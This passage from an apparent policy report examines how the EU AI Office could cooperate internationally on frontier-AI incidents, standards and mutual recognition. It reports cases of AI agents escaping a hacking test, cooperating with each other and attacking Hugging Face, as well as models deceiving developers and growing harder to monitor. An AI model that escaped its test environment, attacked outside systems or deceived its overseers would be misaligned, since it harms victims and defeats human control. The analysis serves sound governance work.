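The attack began 46 days after OpenAI's staff first saw its models on the open internet, and 14 days after the June alert. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses, an outside authority could have learned of the escape in late May. That authority could have asked why the test was continuing, or suggested that OpenAI disconnect it until the fault was fixed. A report alone would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI already had the information and kept the test running, and the AI Office could not enforce the Act until August.

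Cooperation could still have helped after the attack, though less. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later. With a shared procedure, an authority could have sent a description of the attack to all frontier developers on the first day and asked each to check its running tests. OpenAI might then have found and stopped its agents sooner. According to Constantin, the agents did much of the damage within 13 hours, so a procedure that starts with a report from the victim would probably not have saved Hugging Face, but it could have protected the next target.

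A shared procedure would also have given the institutes a defined role. For example, the AI Office could have told UK AISI and CAISI, without naming OpenAI, that agents in a hacking test had escaped and cooperated with each other. The institutes could then have looked for the same behaviour in other models.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own. But when an incident involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the government learned of it weeks after the developer did.

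Besides affecting the government's trust in the developer, such a delay keeps the breached organisation from closing the security gap, checking whether anyone saw patients' records, and warning those patients. If a legal reporting deadline starts when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, late notice from the developer also postpones every report the organisation has to make.

The European rules would not have solved this problem. Article 55 requires developers to report to the AI Office and to national authorities in the EU, but not to foreign governments or victims. Even if the developer had reported the incident to the Office on the first day, Article 55 would not have required the Office to tell the Australian government, and the confidentiality rules in Article 78 would have limited what it could share. An effective procedure would require the developer to notify the affected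 organisation directly, at the same time as its regulator.

### The Commission's questions of November 2026

The Commission has received reports on the incidents but not a complete account. On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she wanted to know how many incidents there had been, in total and in Europe, and which models were responsible. According to the Rapporteur report that Uuk summarises, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

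Before these questions, the developers had already answered the general requests of August. In October, the Office asked both companies for more information because it found the documents they had supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also dates the request for details of the breaches to October. The November questions most likely followed up on the October ones.

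In early December, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that both companies had replied and that the Commission was assessing their replies, which it has not published. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January, and suggested that the incidents might amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission takes that view, the companies will probably dispute the scope of the Act.

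Virkkunen admitted to ECO that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. This is a serious weakness in any system that relies on developers to report. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* lists fines among the penalties for failing to report, but larger fines would only partly address the weakness, because a developer cannot report an attack it has not noticed. The Office also needs reports from victims, cyber response teams and outside evaluators.

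### Common definitions

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has done the most work on common terms. In 2024 it defined an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards therefore include many near misses. The kinds of harm it lists are close to those in the AI Act. In 2025 the OECD proposed a common format for incident reports, with a few mandatory fields and many optional ones.

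The Commission wants its draft guidance on incidents with high-risk systems to align with international initiatives such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, a public database (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The Monitor is useful for studying trends, but because it draws on news reports, authorities cannot use it to learn of an incident that a developer has kept private.

Governments can benefit from common terms even if their laws require reports of different kinds of incidents. California can continue to require reports of deceptive models, and the EU reports of rights violations, as long as both record the date, the model, the type of harm and the countries affected in the same way. Governments could agree on a shared form more easily than on a shared law, and developers could answer most of the questions once.

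However, the OECD's definition of a hazard is too broad to base a reporting duty on, because almost any flaw in a capable model could plausibly lead to harm. It would be better to require near-miss reports when an AI system, without permission, leaves its test environment or reaches an outside organisation's systems. That rule would have covered the escape of 26 May, but not the thousands of worrying answers that models give in ordinary tests.

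### A shared register

Authorities from several countries would use a shared register to record the incidents reported to them. With it, they could answer Virkkunen's question about how many incidents there have been, and they would see whether the same fault had appeared at two developers. A single authority may regard an escape as one company's mistake, but five similar entries would point to a weakness in how the industry tests its models.

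A complete register would also be dangerous if it leaked, because detailed reports describe weaknesses that other attackers could use. Developers would probably write shorter and more cautious reports if they expected ten governments to read them. The confidentiality rules would keep some European reports out of the register anyway.

Participants could limit the register to a few facts, such as the date, the type of event, the countries affected and the authority that holds the full report. An institute that needed more would ask that authority. Such an entry contains little that could help an attacker, although a reader may still guess the developer. The Network could host a trial version, but its members are technical bodies, and many reports will go to cyber or emergency authorities instead. Unless those authorities agreed to contribute, the register would miss much of what victims report.

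### A contact point in each country

Each country could name one office that receives urgent messages about AI incidents at any hour and passes them to the right authority. This would cost little and would have helped most in the Medicare case, because a developer or the AI Office would have known whom to call in Australia without first working out which department runs the portal.

The contact point should usually be a national cyber response team rather than an AI safety institute. Only ten governments belong to the Network, while most countries already have a cyber response team that works with foreign counterparts. Parties to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime also maintain 24-hour contact points for investigations. For the EU, the AI Office could receive reports about models and forward urgent ones to the national cyber response teams. The single points of contact that member states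 have named under the AI Act would need longer hours and technical staff to do this work.

The participants would need regular exercises, because nobody is obliged to use a list of telephone numbers, and people stop answering if nobody calls for a year. A simulation of the Hugging Face attack would be a good start.

### An international incident protocol

The idea of an international incident protocol came up in the European Parliament in September 2026. Such a protocol would specify who informs whom, how quickly, and what recipients may do with the information. The United States and China announced their own AI incident channel that month, but two governments cannot warn everyone an AI agent might attack.

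The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations are a useful model. They require a state to notify the organisation within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international health emergency. The organisation can also act on unofficial reports, including from the press, and ask the state concerned to verify them. For AI, a similar verification rule would be at least as valuable as another reporting duty. Australia could have used such a rule, as could the Commission when it read about incidents in the newspapers.

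The health rules also show the limits of a protocol. States have sometimes reported late because they feared restrictions on travel and trade. AI developers and their governments have similar reasons to wait, since an early report may lower a company's share price or lead to an investigation. A protocol with no means of enforcement would depend on laws such as the AI Act to press developers to report.

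A procedure for handling cross-border incidents would have to work without a new treaty at first, because negotiating one could take years. The AI Office, UK AISI and a few national cyber authorities could agree on a voluntary procedure and open it to others. Some countries where attacks happen would not take part, but they could still receive warnings through their cyber response teams.

### Speed, secrecy and false alarms

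Reports written quickly are often wrong. On 16 July, anyone naming the developer or government behind the attack on Hugging Face would have had little evidence. A mistaken accusation could start a diplomatic crisis with a foreign state or drive away a company's customers.

Waiting for certainty also delays warnings. OpenAI took about six weeks after the attack to publish its full account, which was reasonable for a careful investigation but far too long for a warning. The EU's cybersecurity laws already address this problem by requiring an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report later. Reporting on frontier models should follow the same pattern. The Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which is too long for a first message given how quickly these agents acted.

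The first message should describe the observable facts, such as the type of target and the signs others can look for, and label the cause as unconfirmed. It should go to the affected organisations and the contact points but not to the public. The rule that recipients need the sender's permission to share information should not apply when someone faces immediate danger. The developer's name and technical details could follow through a more restricted channel.

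Too many warnings would also be harmful. If developers reported every odd action by an agent, the AI Office's small safety team would spend its time sorting messages, and response teams abroad would begin to ignore them. The narrow trigger for near misses would help, and so would a simple way to withdraw mistaken warnings. Authorities should not punish a developer for an early report made in good faith and later corrected, because a developer that fears punishment for a false alarm will wait until it is sure.

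## Cooperating with regulators outside the EU

The table orders the main forms of cooperation by how much decision-making power each side gives up. Neither side gives up any when the AI Office warns another government about a rogue agent, but the EU would give up a lot if it promised to accept that government's safety assessments.

| Form | Meaning | What each side gives up | Legal instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
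| Dialogue | Officials explain their rules and plans to each other | Staff time | None, though a joint statement often announces it |
| Information exchange | Each side sends the other findings or documents | Some control over what it sends | None for public material; a confidentiality arrangement for the rest |
| Common standards | Both sides use the same definitions, methods or specifications | Some freedom to write their own technical rules | A standards body's procedure, then a law or guidance that refers to the standard |
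| Reliance | One side uses the other's assessment as evidence but still decides for itself | Some first-hand knowledge | Domestic law that permits it; no treaty |
| Mutual recognition | Each side accepts the other's assessments as if they were its own | The right to insist on its own assessment in ordinary cases | A binding international agreement |

The AI Office can start a dialogue on its own, and Commission departments can sign administrative arrangements, which are non-binding written plans for cooperation. The Council must authorise negotiations for a binding agreement and then conclude it, usually with Parliament's consent.

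The Commission has exceeded its powers in this area before. In 1991 it signed an agreement with the United States on cooperation between competition authorities. The Court of Justice annulled the Commission's act in 1994 because the power to conclude such agreements belonged to the Council, and the agreement had to be approved again the following year. In 2016 the Court also annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding text with Switzerland, because the text set EU policy and the Council had not approved it. The Commission could probably make an arrangement on test methods without the Council's approval, but it would probably need that approval for a memorandum with a foreign government on how much risk from frontier AI is acceptable, even if neither side intends the memorandum to be binding.

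### What the EU has agreed so far

The dialogue with the United States has produced little. On 11 July 2024 the directors of the AI Office and the US institute, Lucilla Sioli and Elizabeth Kelly, led technical talks in Washington. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024), the main topics were watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content, government computing infrastructure, and AI for societal good, specifically weather modelling. The main topics did not include testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The talks were part of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, whose ministers have apparently not met since April 2024. The two bodies do not seem to have held a second session, and they now deal with each other mainly through the Network.

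The most specific arrangement is with Singapore. The signatories in November 2024 were the Commission's services and Singapore's digital ministry, as EU Reporter's *EU and Singapore strengthen co-operation on AI safety* explains, although the work itself falls to the AI Office and Singapore's institute. Connected Automated Driving's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024) lists its subjects, all concerning the safety of general-purpose models:

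- exchange of information and best practices;
- joint testing and evaluation;
- tools and benchmarks;
- standardisation;
- research on safe and trustworthy AI.

A year later, ministers from both sides "reaffirmed the willingness to implement" the arrangement, according to the *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting* (2025) from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. This is weak wording for a document already signed. On evaluation, the ministers said only that they intended to continue exploring exchanges about language models, for example between a European consortium for language technology and SEA-LION, Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Both institutes had run tests in the joint exercise of July 2025, but they did so as members of the Network and might have taken part without a bilateral arrangement.

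Japan has a digital partnership with the EU, but the two apparently had not signed an arrangement on AI by May 2026. The planned arrangement is to cover research, innovation and safety. EU-Japan Centre's *EU and Japan accelerate cooperation on AI, data, quantum and chips* describes only a commitment to conclude it, and Agence Europe's *EU and Japan seek to strengthen cooperation on data exchange* also treats the agreement on AI safety as a future one. However, the *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, can be read as if the two sides were signing it that May.

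South Korea is at a similar stage. EU and South Korean leaders agreed in June 2026 to conclude a cooperation arrangement on AI, according to the *Joint Statement following the 11th European Union* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). They also agreed to work towards negotiations on exchanging classified information. A deal on classified information could matter more for AI safety than the AI arrangement, because the most dangerous test results may be classified. The partners planned to hold their next digital council in Brussels in the second half of 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union and Republic of Korea issued joint statement following third meeting* (2025).

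The EU and Korea also signed a Digital Trade Agreement at the June summit, and this one is binding. EEAS's *EU-Republic of Korea for a new era together* (2026) lists a ban on the mandatory transfer of source code among the agreement's provisions. The AI Office should expect Korean developers to cite this ban when it uses its power to request a model's source code for an evaluation. The objection would probably fail, because EU trade agreements normally contain an exception for regulators' investigations.

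Canada and the EU signed a memorandum of understanding on AI in December 2025. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the memorandum's main aims as faster adoption of AI, responsible development, and closer work on frameworks, standards and skills. Safety is less prominent. In the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025), the two sides plan to deepen contact between the Canadian institute and the AI Office, and mention "the possibility" of more detailed cooperation later. They are more ambitious about trade in products, where they want exploratory talks on mutual recognition.

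### The planned partnership with the United Kingdom

Niestadt (2026) found in *EU-UK digital cooperation*, written for the European Parliament's research service, that the EU and Britain have so far cooperated mostly through dialogue, exchanges of information and joint work in international bodies. Their leaders met in Brussels on 20 November 2026 and promised more organised cooperation. They also concluded, in the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026), that their existing trade treaty works well despite some barriers, so the new plans will add to it rather than replace it.

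Paragraph 54 contains the plan for an EU-UK Digital Partnership. According to *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*, by the British technology trade association techUK, the partnership is to start early in 2027 "in areas that could cover" AI, including its security and safety, as well as quantum technology, digital identity and online safety. The word "could" means the negotiators may still leave AI safety out. Shepherd (2026), in *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*, reports that the partnership's structure is not yet settled and that each side keeps its "regulatory autonomy". The plan therefore does not commit Britain to following the AI Act or the EU to accepting British test results.

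The leaders made a firmer promise on cybersecurity. techUK quotes a commitment to improve preparedness, "including through exercises", and to coordinate responses to hostile actors. The officials who run these exercises could include a simulated attack by AI agents without waiting for the digital partnership. The next EU-UK Cyber Dialogue was due in December 2026.

The open wording gives the AI Office an opportunity to agree on specific work with UK AISI. They could start with the subjects listed in the Singapore arrangement, and UK AISI has more to offer than Singapore on most of them. A short annex naming the two bodies, the people responsible and a first joint project would be more useful than another general statement of shared values.

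### Institutes on one side, regulators on the other

Almost all these arrangements connect the AI Office with institutes and ministries that have little or no legal power over frontier developers. Several foreign authorities now have such power, but most are in American states with which the EU has announced no arrangement on AI.

| Partner | Technical institute | Body with legal power specifically over frontier developers | Position with the EU in late 2026 |
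|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal level | CAISI | None | Technical dialogue in July 2024 |
| California | None | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | No announced arrangement |
| New York | None | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General, from January 2027 | No announced arrangement |
| South Korea | Yes | Ministry of Science and ICT | AI arrangement agreed in principle |
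| Japan | Yes | None that can fine; the government can investigate and advise | AI arrangement planned |
| Singapore | Yes | None | Arrangement since November 2024 |
| Canada | Yes | None | Memorandum since December 2025 |
| United Kingdom | UK AISI | None | Digital partnership planned |

Many of these countries also have privacy, competition or consumer protection regulators that can act against AI companies under general laws. They can be useful partners when a case concerns personal data or misleading claims, but they do not supervise how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

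The Commission department that contains the AI Office already works with foreign regulators. In May 2024 it signed an administrative arrangement with Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to support enforcement of EU and British laws on online platforms. Niestadt lists joint training, expert dialogues and studies on subjects such as the protection of minors. The department has a similar arrangement with Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which said the two signed it "in their respective capacities as enforcers". The AI Office could use the same form of agreement for frontier AI. The Korean ministry would be its best counterpart at present, because it has legal powers and belongs to a national government that already wants an arrangement.

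### The foreign laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework.

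New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely resembles California's law, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Illinois has also regulated frontier developers, through SB 315.

Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is broader and, like the EU's Act, covers AI in sensitive uses as well as the most powerful systems. If a system was trained with at least 10^26 operations and meets further criteria, its developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate and order corrections. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government promised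 not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine is too small to matter to a large American developer, which will take the ministry seriously to protect its reputation in Korea and its access to the Korean market.

The compute thresholds alone mean that regulators cover different models. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but falls below the thresholds in California and Korea. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations exceeds all three thresholds. The AI Office will therefore supervise some models that no foreign regulator covers, and it can expect little help with cases involving them.

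### One safety framework for three jurisdictions

Suppose an American developer with revenue of several billion dollars trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the model meets Korea's further criteria. The developer has signed the Code of Practice and wants to write one safety framework for Europe, California and Korea. The framework would describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, which results would lead to stronger safeguards, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and who in the company decides whether to release a model.

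| Question | Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | Korea, AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks must it cover? | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; other systemic risks the developer identifies | Risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one incident and in certain listed ways | Risks throughout the system's life cycle, with details left to the ministry |
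| Who receives it? | The AI Office, in full; the public gets a summary where this helps to manage systemic risk | The public, with limited redactions | The ministry receives the results of the safety measures |
| How often must the developer review it? | At least once a year | At least once a year; changes public within 30 days, with reasons | Not fixed in the Act |
| What about outside evaluators? | Required, with exceptions | The framework must describe how the developer uses them | Not required by the Act |
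| What else must the developer send or publish? | A detailed report on each model before it reaches the EU market | A shorter public report at each release; regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | Results of its risk management |

Most of the text can serve all three purposes. The sections on testing, security, internal responsibility and incident response cover similar questions everywhere, and Korea's duties are general enough to allow a method designed for the other two. The company's engineers would not need to run a separate set of hacking tests for each government.

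A framework that the company wrote mainly for California would still fall short of the Code in several places. Harmful manipulation, such as persuading large numbers of people to act against their interests, is one of the Code's four specified risks, but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not list it separately. The Code also requires the developer to define levels of risk in advance and justify why the remaining risk is acceptable, while California gives the developer more freedom over both.

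A framework written for the Code would have different gaps elsewhere. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The EU requires no equivalent report and may have no authority over a purely internal model. Korea requires foreign companies above certain sizes to appoint a local representative, and a framework cannot satisfy that requirement. Each jurisdiction also has its own deadlines for reporting incidents.

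One drawback of the single document is that every ambitious promise a developer includes to satisfy the AI Office also becomes enforceable in California, which can fine developers for not following their published frameworks. The developer's lawyers may respond by keeping the public text vague and putting the details in a confidential European annex. That would be legal in many cases, but Californians would learn less about the developer's safety measures, and frameworks would be harder to compare.

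The AI Office needs no agreement with California to compare the public framework with the full European version and ask the developer to explain any difference. If the developer tells Californians that it would delay a release after a certain test result, but tells the AI Office that it would only review the matter, one of the two texts is misleading.

### Can the AI Office deal directly with American states?

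Nothing in EU law prevents the AI Office from talking to Californian officials. Its founding decision mentions cooperation with countries outside the EU and international organisations, and California is neither, but an exchange of views hardly needs a special mandate. The EU has had an office in San Francisco since 2022 to deal with technology companies and public bodies there. Direct contact between European and US state regulators is not new either. France's data protection authority signed a declaration of cooperation with California's privacy agency in 2024.

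A written arrangement needs more care on the American side because the US Constitution bars states from entering into an "agreement or compact" with a foreign power without the consent of Congress. Courts have applied this mainly to agreements that increase a state's power at the expense of the federal government. In 2020, a federal court upheld the link between California's carbon market and Quebec's after the first Trump administration sued California over it. A non-binding arrangement on training and test methods would be much more modest than a shared carbon market, so it should be lawful.

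Cooperating with US states would be riskier politically. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. His officials could present an arrangement between the EU and California as a joint attempt to regulate American companies without the federal government's knowledge. The states could lose more than the EU, since the dispute might give Congress another reason to override their laws. The AI Office should inform the federal government of its contacts with states and avoid public language about joint enforcement.

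Confidential material is harder to share. Article 78 of the AI Act allows exchanges with "regulatory authorities of third countries". California's Attorney General is more clearly a regulatory authority than UK AISI is, but it is less clear whether a state authority counts as one "of" the United States. A developer could also question whether California's public records law would keep a document sent from Brussels confidential. SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports and internal-risk summaries from disclosure under that law, but it was not written for letters from a foreign regulator.

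The AI Office can learn a good deal from public material in the meantime. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information about critical safety incidents. If the report includes several cases of models deceiving their developers and the AI Office has heard of only one, the AI Office will know to ask about such cases.

The summaries of internal use are the best reason for the AI Office to work more closely with California. They could show, months before a European release, that a company considers its newest model unusually dangerous. California would need the developer's consent to forward them, and the developer might refuse. But the AI Office could ask signatories of the Code to send it the same summaries voluntarily, which would take them almost no extra work.

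### What standards could add

If the three jurisdictions referred to the same technical standard for, for example, protecting model weights, the developer could follow it once and cite it in all three. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. In the EU, a developer that follows a formally accepted standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. This presumption can apply to general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, but JTC 21, the European standards committee, has concentrated on high-risk systems.

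The main international forum for AI standards is a joint subcommittee of two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each national delegation has one vote. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) considers this subcommittee more promising than the UN's telecommunications agency, which some major American companies have left because of weak procedures and politically motivated proposals. CEN and CENELEC can adopt ISO and IEC texts as European standards under long-standing agreements, so work done internationally need not be repeated in Europe.

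European standards bodies cannot always copy international standards. ISO and IEC published a standard for managing AI in an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023, but the European committee JTC 21 is writing its own standard for quality management under the AI Act. It is doing so because the international standard helps an organisation manage its own objectives, while the Act protects people's health, safety and rights. A developer with an ISO certificate would therefore have some useful records but not proof that it complies with European law.

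Fort identifies other limits of the ISO and IEC process. It is slow, normally revises a standard only every five years, and depends on members' proposals instead of setting its own agenda. Most of its standards are behind a paywall because the organisations need the income. Its early work on AI was general and contained little specific to frontier models. The paywall has weakened in Europe since the Court of Justice decided in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to standards that form part of EU law.

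Fort's solution is to involve safety institutes, which have technical staff and public funding and do not depend on selling documents. She compares three groups of countries on how quickly they could respond to new technology, how legitimate others would consider their standards, and how much expertise they would have.

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
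| The signatories of the Seoul Declaration, including the EU, UK and US | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, possibly with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The worldwide membership of the ISO/IEC subcommittee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

The groups can work in parallel, and the institutes can take part in each to keep the results consistent. This is sensible, but the realistic examples have changed in the past two years. The first group largely overlaps with the Network, whose members now avoid questions of acceptable risk and could hardly agree on safety thresholds. They could write measurement standards, which Fort also assigns to this group. Her example for the second group has held up better than most proposals from 2024. The United States and China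 announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, and a common format for incident reports would be a natural first standard for that channel.

The low rating for worldwide expertise seems too harsh if institutes take part through their national delegations, since the same specialists could then write the drafts in both places. The main problem is speed. A standard that takes three years to write and five to revise suits stable subjects, such as terminology, record-keeping and the protection of weights, but it is a poor way to specify the hacking tasks that a new model should be tested on.

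Bilateral work can shorten the process a little. Canada's standards council exchanges information on AI standards with CEN and CENELEC, according to the Government of Canada. Japan's industrial standards committee is moving towards becoming a companion body of CENELEC. Britain's standards body remained a full member of both European organisations after Brexit, so British experts can help write the standards that support the AI Act, even though British evaluators have no role in enforcing it. This may be the easiest way for UK AISI to influence European practice without handling developers' confidential information.

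### Reliance without a treaty

Reliance is easier to arrange than mutual recognition because either side can begin without the other. Since January 2024, the British medicines regulator has had a faster procedure for medicines that certain foreign regulators, including the American and European ones, have already approved. The British regulator uses their assessments but makes its own decision and can still refuse approval. The foreign regulators did not have to accept British assessments in return.

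The AI Office could do the same with parts of its work. If UK AISI tested the security of a developer's servers six months ago and the developer consents to disclosure, the Office could read the report and check that nothing important has changed, instead of repeating the tests. It would need to know exactly which model was tested, what access the testers had and how uncertain the results are, since test scores are comparable only under similar conditions. It would also have to give its own reasons in any decision, because a court would review the Commission's judgment, not the institute's.

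However, reliance can gradually become automatic. An overworked official may start accepting the conclusions of foreign reports without reading them. The EU would then have mutual recognition without the checks that normally come first. The Office could prevent this by repeating a small, random share of the tests it relies on.

### Twenty-one years for medicines inspections

The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998. Its annex on medicines was supposed to let each side accept the other's factory inspections after a three-year transition. The two sides never completed the necessary assessments, and that part of the agreement did not come into operation.

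They tried again in the 2010s. A 2012 US law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearer authority to recognise foreign inspections, and from 2014 the two sides assessed each other's inspectorates. FDA staff observed audits of European national authorities, examining their laws, training, inspection reports and ability to enforce the rules. In 2017 the two sides agreed that the FDA could share complete inspection reports, including trade secrets.

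When the new annex took effect in November 2017, the FDA recognised the inspectorates of only eight member states. It added the others as it finished assessing them. It recognised the last of the then 28 member states in July 2019, five years after the joint assessments began and 21 years after the original agreement.

Even so, the agreement is narrow. It covers whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice, such as keeping equipment clean and checking each batch, but it excludes some kinds of product. The FDA and the European authorities still decide separately whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell. Either side can also do its own inspection of a factory if it has a reason.

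### Aviation safety and the Boeing 737 MAX

The aviation agreement covers more. The EU and the United States signed it in June 2008, and it entered into force in May 2011. It built on decades of bilateral agreements between the United States and individual European countries, and the two sides' technical requirements for large aircraft were already similar. Under the agreement, each authority can observe the other's audits, and a joint board deals with disagreements.

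Recognition also varies with the risk. Each side accepts the other's approval of many standard parts without further review. For a new type of airliner, each side still validates the other's certificate, concentrating on features that are new or important for safety.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators traced the crashes largely to a flight control system that the American aviation authority had not examined closely enough before certifying the aircraft. Europe's aviation safety agency suspended flights a day before the American authority did. It then reviewed the design itself and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the Americans. It has since examined American designs more closely.

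The case supports both sides of the argument about recognition. Europe had relied on an American assessment that turned out to be poor, but the European agency still had enough engineers and legal authority to stop flights and examine the aircraft itself. An authority that had dismissed its specialists because a partner did the work would have had to wait for the partner to correct the mistake.

### What frontier AI lacks

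Mutual recognition requires an official document that the other regulator can accept, such as a factory inspection report or an aircraft type certificate. The AI Act does not require a general-purpose model to obtain a certificate before sale. The developer assesses its own model, and the AI Office may examine it later. If the EU and Korea agreed to recognise each other's model assessments now, neither would have an official document to send.

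Some high-risk AI products need an outside assessment. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, testing organisations in a country that has an agreement with the EU can be authorised to do this work. The plan for talks with Canada refers to that procedure and to an existing protocol in the EU-Canada trade agreement, under which each side can accept the other's conformity assessments. CDE Almería's *EU and the Republic of Korea reinforce tech and digital cooperation* reports that Korea and the EU are exploring the same idea. In June 2026, the EU was completing its internal procedures for opening talks with Korea on a general agreement, according to 1848's *EU and Republic of Korea bolster strategic partnership*. These agreements could one day let a Canadian laboratory assess a medical device that contains AI for the European market, but they would not cover the model behind a chatbot.

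Medicines and aviation regulators also had detailed rules that changed little from year to year. They could read hundreds of old inspection reports and check whether the other side's inspectors had found what their own would have found. Frontier evaluators have run only a few joint exercises and still disagree about basic methods. A five-year assessment, like the one for medicines, would span several generations of models and might show only that an institute was good at testing chatbots no longer in use.

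Finally, the partners in both older agreements were regulators of similar strength. When an FDA inspector finds a dangerous factory, the FDA can keep its products out of the American market. UK AISI can find a dangerous model but cannot keep it off the British market, and it may not have seen the version the company sells. Korea has a law and a ministry to enforce it, but little experience applying it. California can fine companies but has no technical institute of its own.

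Only the last of these gaps needs new laws. The AI Office could begin with the step that came before recognition in the medicines process, when regulators observed each other's work. It could invite UK AISI and the Korean institute to observe its test of a model already on the market and criticise the method, and send its own staff to observe one of their tests. After a dozen such visits, the three would have a record of where their judgments agreed and differed. The EU and the United States had no such record when they signed their first agreement in 1998.

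## The arguments for and against aligned international oversight

Regulators who observe each other's tests learn whether their judgments agree, but each country's rules stay as they are. Many politicians and researchers want governments to align the rules as well, so that one set of practices would satisfy all of them. Their argument has four premises:

1. Harms from frontier AI cross borders.
2. A few developers serve all the large markets.
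3. Separate rules leave gaps and make developers and regulators repeat work.
4. Aligned rules would reduce the gaps and the repetition without weakening protection.

If all four hold, governments have a good reason to align their rules. They would not yet have a reason to create a world regulator, because national authorities could enforce aligned rules themselves.

### Testing the premises

Some of the harms that the AI Act covers clearly cross borders. In 2026, AI agents attacked targets in Europe, Australia and the United States. Virkkunen warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. But a hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men harms applicants where the employer uses it, and a foreign government has little reason to care. Cross-border harm is therefore a reason to align rules on cyberattacks,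 weapons and loss of control, but not on AI in general.

It is also largely true that a few developers serve all the large markets. The briefing note for EU leaders' November 2026 meeting in Dublin listed Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers for computing power, advanced models, chips and cloud services, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). Openly available models are an exception, because anyone can download and alter them. Concentration also slightly weakens the case for an agreement. If five companies supply everyone, one strict regulator with a large market may be able to change their practices worldwide alone.

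The evidence on repeated compliance work is mixed. Tech Policy Press cites a 2023 estimate by APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, that compatible rules could increase cross-border AI services by 11 to 44 percent a year. The range is wide and covers all kinds of AI services. For frontier developers, the burden looks modest because they can use most of one safety framework in Europe, California and Korea.

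Gaps are the more serious problem. Some models that the EU treats as risky fall below the Californian and Korean thresholds, the AI Act largely does not cover models used only inside the company that developed them, and no European rule requires a developer to warn a victim in Australia. United Nations University also warns that companies could exploit poorly coordinated rules and set off a regulatory race to the bottom. In 2024 Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, called for an international reporting regime for developers and the companies that supply their computing power. Such a regime would help governments detect attempts to avoid domestic rules, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024).

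Frontier developers have shown little sign so far of moving abroad to escape regulation. Moving a laboratory means moving researchers and data centres, which costs much more than keeping a product out of a strict market. In 2024, for example, Meta kept models that handle both images and text out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

The claim that alignment would not weaken protection is the most doubtful, and it depends on what governments agree. Under a common minimum, every government adopts at least the agreed duties and may add its own, which closes gaps but leaves developers facing extra demands in some places. A uniform rule ends the repetition because no government may ask for more, but it lowers protection wherever national law was stricter. Governments can't get the full benefit of both, and those that care most about safety should prefer the common minimum.

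### A game with two jurisdictions

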